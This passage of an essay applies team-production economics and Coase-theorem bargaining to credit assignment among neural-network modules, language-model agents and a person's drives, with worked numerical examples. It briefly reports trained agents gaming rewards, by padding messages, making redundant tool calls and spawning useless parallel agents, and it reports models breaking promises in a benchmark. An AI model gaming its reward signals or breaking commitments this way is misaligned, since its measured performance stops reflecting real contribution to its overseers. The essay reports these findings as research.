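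For example, suppose two parts exert efforts a₁ and a₂ and together produce output a₁ + a₂, and each part's effort costs it half the square of that effort. The efficient effort is 1 for each. Output is then 2, effort costs 0.5 each, and the surplus is 1. If the parts share output equally, each gets only half of what its extra effort adds, so it chooses an effort of 0.5. Output falls to 1, effort costs 0.125 each, and the surplus is 0.75. Other fixed splits are worse. Giving one part three quarters of the output, for instance, reduces the surplus to about 0.69.

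In this example, the loss from equal sharing grows quickly with the number of parts:

| Number of parts | Highest possible surplus | Surplus with equal sharing | Share obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.95 | 19% |

The theorem's conclusion can fail when agents are risk-averse. Rasmusen (1987) showed that such agents can have an efficient contract that balances the budget. If output is too low, the team fines one agent at random and shares the fine among the others. The average payment stays the same, but risk-averse agents will work to avoid the random fine.

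*How to share it out* (2017) shows that a budget-balanced rule can produce efficient effort if the team can base pay on an imperfect ranking of its members' efforts. Suppose the two parts split output equally, and the part that ranks second pays 0.5 to the one that ranks first. A part that ranks first therefore receives 0.5 instead of paying it, a difference of 1. If an extra 0.1 of effort adds 0.1 to output and raises a part's chance of ranking first by 5 percentage points, the part gains 0.05 from its share of output and 0.05 from the ranking, which equals the 0.1 it adds. If the ranking were half as sensitive to effort, the payment would have to be twice as large. The parts therefore need more information than the total, but they don't need an exact measure of each contribution.

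### An outsider who breaks the budget

Holmström's remedy was to drop the requirement that payments add up to output. The online notes *Holmstrom (1999)* describe one such scheme. In the two-part example, each part receives 1 if output reaches 2, and loses 1 for every unit of shortfall. A part that cuts its effort from 1 to 0.5 saves 0.375 in effort but loses 0.5 in pay, so it prefers to keep its effort at 1.

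If one part slackened anyway, output would be 1.5 and the two payments would total 1, leaving 0.5 that neither part is allowed to keep. If the parts could split this afterwards, each would recover 0.25, and slackening would be worthwhile after all. To prevent this, they need someone else to take the remainder, or a way to commit to destroying it.

If an outsider takes the remainder, the outsider profits when the team fails. The outsider could offer one part 0.2 to cut its effort to 0.5. That part would end up 0.075 better off, the outsider would gain 0.3, and the other part would lose 0.5 in pay.

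Border describes an all-or-nothing bonus, which might pay each part 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Neither part then gains by slacking while the other works. But a part that expects the other to do nothing would have to produce 2 alone, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.9, so it does nothing too.

In an artificial agent, the training procedure could be the outsider. According to the lecture notes *moral hazard*, efficient incentives require paying every member the whole output plus or minus a fixed amount. A firm would need outside money to do this, but a reward signal is only a number, which a program can send to every module. The program has no budget to balance and gains nothing when the modules fail. A person may have something similar if a good morning strengthens every habit that was active the night before, without dividing the credit among them.

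This solution is not available if the parts are rewarded with something scarce. If modules earn computing time, a designer who wants to reward each of them for the whole output has to keep some time in reserve. Drives that reward each other with future evenings have only a fixed number of evenings to divide. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that a team that works together repeatedly can do without an outsider by using bonuses that its members have reason to keep paying. Drives that used this method would depend on enforcing their promises to one another.

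### Parts that are worth nothing alone

Even perfect measurement may not show how to divide the output. Suppose two parts make 10 together and nothing alone. Removing either would reduce output by 10, so each has a marginal contribution of 10, and giving each that amount would take 20. If either part could make 10 alone and they made only 10 together, each would have a marginal contribution of zero. Marginal contributions add up to the output only in special cases, such as when the parts' effects add together.

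Parts that can observe each other's effort can still make an efficient deal by paying for the effort itself, but they have to know what the effort costs as well as what it produces. Suppose that in the first case, participating costs one part 6 and the other 2. The project is worthwhile because it produces 10 at a total cost of 8, but an equal split would pay the first part only 5, so it would stay out. Payments of 7 and 3 would satisfy both, but the parts couldn't work this out from their contributions, which are identical.

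### How machine learning assigns credit

A neural network may have billions of connections, and training has to determine how to change each one. If the result R depends smoothly on each connection's strength aᵢ, the gradient ∂R/∂aᵢ measures the effect of a small change in that connection alone. Backpropagation calculates all the gradients in a single backward pass, which takes about twice as much computing as running the network once. Measuring contributions therefore doesn't require a separate experiment for each connection, which is the best reason to expect low measurement costs inside an artificial agent.

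However, backpropagation requires a known, differentiable formula linking each part to the result, and there rarely is one when the result depends on the outside world, such as a customer's reaction to a robot. A standard alternative makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Every part then learns from the same reward, which also depends on what the other parts did.

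In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a way to remove much of this noise, now usually called a difference reward:

Dᵢ = R(z) − R(z with part i's action replaced by a default)

where z is the set of all the parts' actions. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls one version the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the part had never existed. Nothing a part does can change the second term, so any action that raises the part's difference reward also raises the total. But the subtraction removes much of the variation caused by the others.

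*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested difference rewards on agents that each chose a night to visit a bar that was less enjoyable when crowded. Agents that all received the total reward found the best arrangement, but took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted and 6,500 weeks when all seven counted equally. Agents that received difference rewards were about five times faster in the first case and more than 30 times faster in the second.

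A third reward divided the total among the agents, so it was the only one that balanced the budget, and it performed worst. To see why, suppose that six visitors enjoy a night worth 12 in total, and a seventh would reduce the total to 11. An equal share would give the seventh about 1.6, and so a reason to come, while the difference reward would give it −1.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that difference rewards usually need a separate simulation for each agent and a sensible default action. They trained a critic to predict the value Q of a set of actions and used it to compare an agent's action with the average of what it might have done:

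Aᵢ = Q(actual actions) − Σ π(u) × Q(actual actions, with agent i doing u instead)

where π(u) is the probability that agent i would choose u. If the critic predicts 10 when the agent helps and 0 when it doesn't, and the agent helps half the time, helping earns 10 − 5 = 5. The critic evaluates all of one agent's alternatives in a single pass. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of one for each of the 100,000 combinations. The credit is only as accurate as the critic's predictions. Researchers still build on this method, as in *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026).

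The Shapley value, a much older idea from game theory, adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the output when it joins:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S runs over all groups that exclude part i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is what a group can produce. An exact calculation requires the output of every possible group, of which there are 1,024 for 10 parts and more than a million for 20. Researchers therefore usually estimate each part's contribution from a sample of groups.

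The table compares the methods for the two parts that make 10 only together.

| Method | Credit to each part | Main computing cost with n parts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 10 | None |
| Gradient, if output is 10 × a₁ × a₂ and both efforts are 1 | 10 | One backward pass |
| Difference reward, with "do nothing" as the default | 10 | n extra runs |
| Counterfactual baseline, if each part helps half the time | 5 | Training a critic, then one pass per part |
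| Shapley value | 5 | Up to 2ⁿ runs |

Only the Shapley value guarantees that credits add up to the output, so it is the natural choice for dividing a fixed budget. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses it to redistribute rewards among self-interested language-model agents. But Holmström's problem still applies. The part whose effort costs 6 would still receive 5 and so wouldn't contribute, while a difference reward of 10 would get it to contribute. Credits that add up to 20 do no harm if the aim is to train the parts.

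### Credit among language-model agents

Language-model agents that communicate in text allow more direct measurement, because a program can restore an earlier point in their conversation and continue it differently. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs in which a Thinker reasons about a mathematics problem and a Solver writes the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus what the Solver scores alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit, whereas a shared reward would reinforce whatever it wrote.

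In the main comparison, this credit beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on the MATH500 benchmark for all four models tested. Other results varied, and on a set of competition problems it raised three models' scores by at least 10 points but reduced the fourth's by 12.5. The method also used extra computing, and it cannot treat both agents alike because removing the Solver leaves no answer to score.

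Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of what it said. Removal also gives the other agents an input they would not normally see. This doesn't affect the ranking of one agent's possible messages, but it can distort the comparisons between agents that are needed to divide payment. Their method replaces a message with others that the same agent might have written, then lets the rest of the team finish the task several times for each replacement.

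On a two-agent team, ranking alternative messages using four continuations of each worked almost as well as using 16. The rankings from four had a correlation of 0.69 with those from an independent set of 16, compared with 0.73 between two independent sets of 16. For a critic trained on the same data, the correlation was only 0.29. When Chen and colleagues trained the team using their credit estimates, it scored 82.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 74.5 per cent for a method that gave every message in a run the same credit.

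Measurement became much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. With the same number of continuations per message, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. It fell mainly because the first agent's choice of message made less difference to the result, though the noise also doubled. By their formula, raising the correlation for ten agents to 0.5 would take roughly 65 continuations of each message in each half instead of two. An agent may not need that many, because mistakes about which message was better matter little when the messages have nearly the same value.

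The method is exact only if the program can restore everything that affects what happens next. It works for agents that read only a recorded text. It would not work for a robot that has broken a vase, or for a person, because the program can't restore the vase or the person's earlier state.

Contributions are also harder to measure when one agent repairs another's error. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) warns that a rule that treats every step after a mistake as invalid would penalise the agents that try to correct it. Similarly, if a person drinks too much and a drive for rest then sends them home, such a rule could blame that drive for the headache.

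### Whether trained parts can shirk

One objection is that this argument applies to workers who choose how hard to work, while a trained component just computes its output. Holmström's result depends on each part alone bearing the cost of its effort. Without that cost, a part that receives any positive share of the output has no incentive to withhold effort, and only the measurement problem remains.

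The objection is right that effort must be costly to each part, but moral hazard can arise even when the parts don't choose their effort. Suppose a designer rewards each of two modules with half of their joint output and charges it a²/2 for the computing time it uses. Training then adjusts each module's effort in proportion to 1/2 − a and stops at 0.5. This is the same effort that the two self-interested parts reached, although neither module has decided anything. If the designer instead trains both modules on total output minus total cost, the adjustment is proportional to 1 − a and effort rises to 1. Moral hazard therefore requires parts with separate objectives. A designer can often avoid creating such parts, but a person's drives toward company and rest have separate objectives from the start.

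A part can also stop contributing when it has no separate objective. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to plan and another to carry out the reasoning. Both agents were the same model with different instructions, and both learned from the final result. During training, the reasoning agent increasingly copied or summarised the planner's messages, or returned blanks. To measure influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and checked how much the next message changed. The pair scored 75.0 on MATH500 before training and 74.4 after.

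Zhang and colleagues traced much of this to a term in the training formula that divides each run's credit by its number of turns. Each turn gets half the credit in a successful two-turn run but only a quarter in a successful four-turn run. Training therefore favours short conversations, and an agent that adds nothing keeps them short. Zhang and colleagues argue that the term also favours short runs when both runs fail, but this seems doubtful, since the larger weight on each turn of a short failure should discourage it more. Removing the term reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Their full method, which also credited each step for its influence on later ones, raised the score to 78.4.

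The reasoning agent gained nothing by withholding effort, and its interests did not differ from the planner's, so an observer who called it a free rider would have been wrong. A part's low contribution is therefore weak evidence of moral hazard until someone has checked how the system assigns credit.

### Telling noise from a strategic response

Random measurement errors slow training, but they raise a part's effort as often as they lower it, and they matter less with more data. A part can also respond strategically, changing its behaviour to raise its measured contribution without raising the output. More data increases the reward for doing this.

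More detailed measurement can create new problems, because agents can exploit each additional thing that earns credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists several examples. When a judge scores messages, agents make them longer. When successful tool calls earn a reward, agents make redundant ones. When a controller earns a bonus for running agents in parallel, it can start agents that do nothing useful. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a language-model system, reportedly used such a bonus early in training and then reduced it to zero.

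These examples show that training can produce behaviour that exploits a measurement, but not that a component recognises when someone is measuring it. The two possibilities need different tests. To test the first, an experimenter could train the two modules from the worked case and vary both the precision of the credit and the rule for sharing it. If noise were the only problem, effort would average about 1 and vary less as the measurements improved. If the sharing rule were the problem, effort would stay near 0.5 however precise the measurements were, and would rise to 1 when each module received its full marginal return.

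To test the second possibility, the experimenter would stop all training and tell the modules before each task whether their individual contributions will count. The announcement should take a form that never appeared in training and carry no information about the task. If a module contributes less when its contribution will not count, it is responding to the measurement itself. If it contributes equally in both cases, there is no evidence of strategy, even if it contributes very little.

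## When do the costs of entering and enforcing a deal prevent it?

In the earlier example, the drives toward company and rest made a deal because its gain of 4 exceeded its cost of 3, and they could settle who would bear that cost as part of the deal. If each drive has to bear its own costs before the bargaining starts, the deal can fail even though it gains more than it costs.

### Paying before the bargaining starts

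*Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (Anderlini and Felli, 2006) shows that, contrary to some textbooks, parties can fail to make a deal whose gains exceed the cost of bargaining when they must bear a cost to enter the negotiation. Its forerunner, *Costly Coasian Contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1997), gives examples of such costs, including arranging to meet, learning the relevant law and finding words precise enough for a contract. For a drive, the equivalent might be the attention a person gives to imagining what the drive would get from a deal.

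Suppose a deal between the two drives would create a surplus of 1, which they would split equally. To take part, the drive for rest must first spend 0.6 and the drive for company 0.2, a total of 0.8, so the deal would leave a joint gain of 0.2. The table lists the result for rest first, then for company.

| | Company pays 0.2 | Company stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Rest pays 0.6 | −0.1 and 0.3 | −0.6 and 0 |
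| Rest stays out | 0 and −0.2 | 0 and 0 |

Rest does better by staying out whatever company does. Company foresees this and stays out too.

Both drives would cover their costs if rest received between 0.6 and 0.8 of the surplus, but rest cannot count on getting that much. By the time they bargain, rest has already spent its 0.6 and cannot recover it by walking away. Its bargaining position is the same as if entry had been free, so company has no reason to offer more than half.

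Matters get worse if company makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, because it will offer rest almost nothing, and rest will not pay even 0.01 to hear it. Taking turns to make offers can help when entry costs are low. Felli's (2009) lecture slides, *EC516 Contracts and Organisations for Research Students*, show that parties who pay to enter each round can then agree only if the surplus left after one round's costs, slightly reduced for delay, is at least as large as each party's own cost. Costs of 0.2 each pass this test easily, but costs of 0.6 and 0.2 fail because they leave only 0.2. Even when the costs pass, the parties may not agree, since neither will pay to enter if it expects the other to stay away.

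The drives might also choose how much to spend on preparation. Suppose that a drive adds √c to the surplus by spending c. The joint gain after costs is largest, at 0.5, when each drive spends 0.25. But each receives only half of what its preparation adds, so it spends 0.0625 and the joint gain is 0.375. They lose a quarter of the possible gain, as did the two parts that shared their output equally.

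### A deal about who pays

Coase's neighbours would try to solve this problem with another bargain. Company could promise rest a payment of between 0.1 and 0.3 on condition that rest spends the 0.6, and both would gain from the main deal. But the drives would have to negotiate this payment too. Suppose entering that negotiation costs each drive 0.01. Once they have spent this, company needs to offer only 0.1 to make rest willing to spend the 0.6. Rest would then break even on the main deal and be 0.01 worse off overall, so it does not enter this negotiation either. A further agreement to cover the 0.01 would have its own entry costs.

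Rest could try to get more by threatening to abandon the main deal unless the payment also covers its 0.01. If company believed the threat, it would pay 0.11. However, carrying out the threat would hurt both drives, so both would have good reason to reconsider. Anderlini and Felli prove that once they exclude threats of this kind, the only remaining outcome in their model is no deal. The assumption that parties always take the available gains once they are bargaining therefore prevents them from starting to bargain.

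This result depends on how the parties set the payment. If the drives split the gain from the main deal equally, company would pay rest 0.2 and each would gain 0.1, which easily covers an entry cost of 0.01. Anderlini and Felli's argument is therefore most convincing when one part can dictate terms to the other.

The problem also disappears if one part can prepare the deal for both. Company would spend its 0.2 and keep 0.3, while rest would receive 0.5 without spending anything. A designer could also make a program reimburse all entry costs from the surplus before dividing the remainder. In the example, each module would get its costs back plus 0.1. The modules would not have to negotiate this rule, so it would not add to their entry costs.

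### Staying away from the meeting

With more than two parts, one may stay out of the bargaining because it expects the others to make the deal without it. Dixit and Olson (2000) argue in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?* that earlier accounts overlooked this choice. If agreement is really voluntary, each party first decides on its own whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain as Coase described.

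A hypothetical robot has ten modules, each of which would get a benefit worth 1 unit of computing time from a repaired camera. The repair takes 4.9 units, split equally among the modules that attend a meeting to arrange it. If all ten attend, each supplies 0.49 units and has a net gain of 0.51. But any one of them could stay away, leave the other nine to arrange the repair, and gain the full 1.

If exactly five attend, none of them can do this. Each pays 0.98 and gains only 0.02, but if one stayed away, the other four would not find the repair worthwhile, and the absent module would lose its 0.02. The outcome is efficient because the camera gets repaired and all ten modules benefit.

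It is also fragile. Attending helps a module only when exactly four others attend, and then it gains 0.02. If attending carries a transaction cost of 0.03, every module does better by staying away, whatever the others do. A transaction cost of 0.03 for each of five modules therefore prevents a joint gain of about 5 for all ten. This illustrates Dixit and Olson's finding that even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient outcome.

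The modules may fail even if attendance is free, because something has to determine which five attend. If they all attend at random with the same positive probability, the equilibrium probability is about 2.4 per cent, and five or more attend fewer than two meetings in a million. In Dixit and Olson's own model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

Later work found that efficiency can depend on the number of parties. Paltseva and Ellingsen model the negotiation of contracts in *Confining the Coase Theorem* and find that two parties always reach an efficient outcome in the equilibria they consider. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, every such equilibrium is inefficient in some situations. Excluding those who don't contribute may not help. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, an earlier paper on shared goods that allow exclusion, Ellingsen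 and Paltseva (2011) show that a party may profit by letting others provide the good and negotiating access afterwards.

Dixit and Olson (1997) outline a form of one remedy, compulsion, in a working-paper version of their article. Compulsion is easier to arrange inside an agent than among citizens. A program can count every module as present and require each one to contribute its share. A person's drives cannot leave the person, but perhaps they affect a decision only when aroused. For example, a drive toward rest that is not aroused at noon contributes nothing to a plan for the evening, though it benefits if another drive leads the person to plan on getting home early.

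### Three parties who cannot settle

Three parties may be unable to agree on terms that last, even if all of them attend and talking is free. In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen gave an example in which two factories, A and B, have the right to pollute, and their smoke harms a laundry, C. The firms can operate alone, make agreements in pairs, or make one agreement among all three.

| Who agrees | Profit of those who agree | Profit of the firm left out |
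|---|---|---|
| A and B | $15,000 | $24,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | $8,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | $3,000 |
| All three | $40,000 | – |

If nobody makes a deal, the total profit is $35,000. If any two of the three make a deal, it is $39,000. The total is highest, at $40,000, when the laundry pays both factories to close.

That arrangement can last only if no pair can do better by leaving it. A and B must therefore receive at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These minimums add up to $82,000, but they count each firm twice, so a stable division requires at least $41,000. The firms have only $40,000. Economists call the set of stable divisions the core, and in this example it is empty.

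Suppose A receives $4,750, B $9,750 and C $25,500. B and C have $35,250 between them and can get $36,000 by dropping A. If B takes $10,000 of that, A and B have $13,000 between them and can get $15,000 by dropping C. This leaves C with $24,000 and a reason to make A or B a better offer. The firms can go on replacing one agreement with another forever.

The cycle would not occur if the laundry had the right to clean air. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) explain in *The empty core in the Coase theorem* that the factories could make at most $15,000 together, while their smoke would reduce the laundry's profit by $16,000. The factories could not afford to buy permission to pollute, so they would stay closed. Who holds the right initially therefore determines whether the efficient arrangement is stable, even though bargaining is free.

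Something similar could happen among drives for company, rest and novelty if any two of them could change the person's plans without the third. The person would then keep changing plans without learning anything new, and an outsider could exploit this by charging each new pair a small fee for arranging its deal. The veto rule prevents this because, once all three drives have agreed, the one that a new deal would leave out can block it.

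### Coase's reply

Coase replied to Aivazian and Callen in a comment also titled *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*. He accepted their arithmetic but rejected their prediction. He followed the cycle through several rounds, with each pair splitting its gain equally, and calculated that A would earn about $4,333 on average, B $9,333 and C $25,333. All three would do better under the original division of the $40,000. Coase expected them to realise this and end the cycle.

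Each firm could still gain for a while by breaking the agreement, so he did not rely on foresight alone and also suggested a penalty clause. A and B would each owe the laundry $10,000 per period if they reopened, and the laundry would owe $20,000 to any firm it excluded by making a deal with the other. With these penalties, no firm would gain by leaving the agreement.

Coase's penalty clause would keep the agreement in force, but someone would have to collect the penalties. It also changes Aivazian and Callen's problem, in which the firms can drop an agreement whenever they like. The firms must still reach the three-way agreement before the clause can bind them. While they are exchanging proposals, any pair can reject the proposed division and suggest one that gives the pair more.

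Coase ended by comparing detailed study of a world without transaction costs to divining the future from the entrails of a goose. But adding those costs does not always help his argument. Aivazian and Callen showed in 2003 that transaction costs can make the cycle more likely, and Guzzini and Palestrini worked out how this effect depends on the way costs rise with the number of parties. The figures below apply their reasoning to the three firms.

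| Cost of an agreement | What all three can share | What stable shares need |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $41,000 |
| $2,000, whatever its size | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| $100 for each member | $39,700 | $40,700 |
| $200 for two members, $600 for three | $39,400 | $40,700 |

A fixed cost of $2,000 makes a stable agreement possible by making it less attractive to leave for a new deal. If the deal instead costs the same amount for each member, the shortfall stays at $1,000. If the cost rises faster than the number of members, the shortfall grows. The cost of deals among an agent's parts may well rise this way, since two parts have only one pair of conflicting aims to reconcile, while three parts have three.

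Guzzini and Palestrini also consider the cost of a bad reputation. A firm that has broken agreements may find it harder to make new ones. If this cost is high enough, three firms that have reached the best agreement will keep it, and a pair that has made a deal will bring in the third firm by unanimous consent. But Guzzini and Palestrini do not claim that the firms are certain to reach an agreement.

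### Enforcement as a running cost

The parts of an agent may have to pay for enforcement each time they use a deal. A clause that costs each part 1 to negotiate and gains it 0.2 per use is worth having if the parts use it often enough. But if enforcement also costs each part 0.25 per use, the clause is never worthwhile, however often they use it. *Costly enforcement of property rights and the Coase theorem* (Alex Robson and Stergios Skaperdas, 2008) studies this kind of expense.

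Putting less effort into enforcement limits what the parts can credibly promise. Suppose again that rest loses 6 if the person stays at the party, company gains 10, and rest holds the entitlement. Company promises to compensate rest tomorrow, and loses 12 if some process in the person checks and finds that it broke the promise. If the process checks half the time, the expected penalty is 6, just enough to support the smallest promise rest would accept. If it checks only a third of the time, the expected penalty is 4. Company would then break any promise that required it to give up more than 4, so rest refuses and the person goes home.

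If each check costs 3, checking half the time costs 1.5 per deal and reduces the surplus from 4 to 2.5. If each check costs 9, enforcement costs 4.5 per deal, which is more than the surplus of 4, so the deal is not worth making. A larger penalty would allow fewer checks, but the penalty can't exceed what a drive has to lose. If the drive for company values all its future evenings at 8, a penalty of 12 can't be imposed on it.

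### Experiments on commitment and contested rights

In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas varied how far participants in a laboratory experiment could commit themselves. The political version of the theorem claims that, without transaction costs, people will agree on efficient policies whatever their relative bargaining power. The experiment supported the theory's main prediction that a greater ability to commit leads to better results for the group. This held even when only some players could commit themselves, and when committing required a transfer of political power.

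Only large improvements in the power to commit had a significant effect on the joint surplus. The example of the promised compensation has a similar threshold. Raising the rate of checks from a fifth to a third would still not make the deal possible, but raising it to a half would. A designer who makes modules' promises more reliable may therefore see no benefit until the improvement is large.

People also cooperated more than the model predicted when they had little power to commit, and less when they had a lot. Some may keep promises out of habit or decency, and others may distrust even a safe promise. Drives may not keep unenforced promises as readily as people do. The language models in CT-Bench often broke theirs.

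These experiments concern promises about how people will use power they have. In *Initially contestable property rights and Coase*, Friesen, MacKenzie and Nguyen (2023) used a laboratory experiment to study parties who bargain over a right that is at first open to contest. The contest can waste the gains from a deal even when the later bargaining is perfect.

Suppose that neither drive holds the entitlement to decide about the party, and that they would split the surplus equally in any later deal. If company wins the entitlement, it gains 10 and rest loses 6. If rest wins, company pays it 8 to stay at the party, and each drive comes out 2 ahead. Winning is therefore worth 8 to each drive. If each drive's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, the best response to an opponent who spends 2 is to spend 2 as well. The drives then spend 4 between them, which is the entire surplus.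 The person stays at the party, as the Coase theorem predicts, but the drives are jointly no better off than if the person had gone straight home.

In a person, such effort might be an hour of inner argument about whether tonight counts as a night off. A habit that settles which drive has the right would save that effort, even if the right sometimes went to the wrong one.

### What could enforce a deal inside an agent

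A program's architecture can enforce deals between its modules. If the program transfers computing time from one module to another as soon as they agree, there is no promise to break. Designing such a system may take a lot of work, but enforcing each deal then takes almost none. This works only for things the program can measure and transfer. People have few mechanisms like this, though falling asleep may be one, since extreme tiredness guarantees some minimum of rest however strong the other drives are.

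A controller can enforce a wider range of deals than a built-in mechanism can, including unforeseen ones, but it uses attention or computing time on each deal. If its checks cost 1.5 units per deal and a built-in mechanism would cost 100 units to create, the mechanism costs less in total from the 67th deal onward. The controller also has to resist selective intervention, or the drives will not trust the deals it enforces.

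Repeated dealing can enforce agreements with only some record of who kept their word, because lasting drives, unlike the successive selves in Ainslie's repeated game, can refuse future deals after a breach. But a drive's expected gains from future deals must at least match what it would save by not paying. If the drive for company owes the drive for rest 8 and gains 2 from each deal, it must expect at least four more deals to have a reason to pay, so each conflict must have at least an 80 per cent chance of leading to another.

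The record may be enough to enforce a deal about a clash that comes up every Friday. But a decision about moving to another city may come up only once or twice in a lifetime, so the threat of refusing the next deal has little force, and nobody would build a special mechanism for it. The drives will probably need a controller to trust each other's promises about such a decision.
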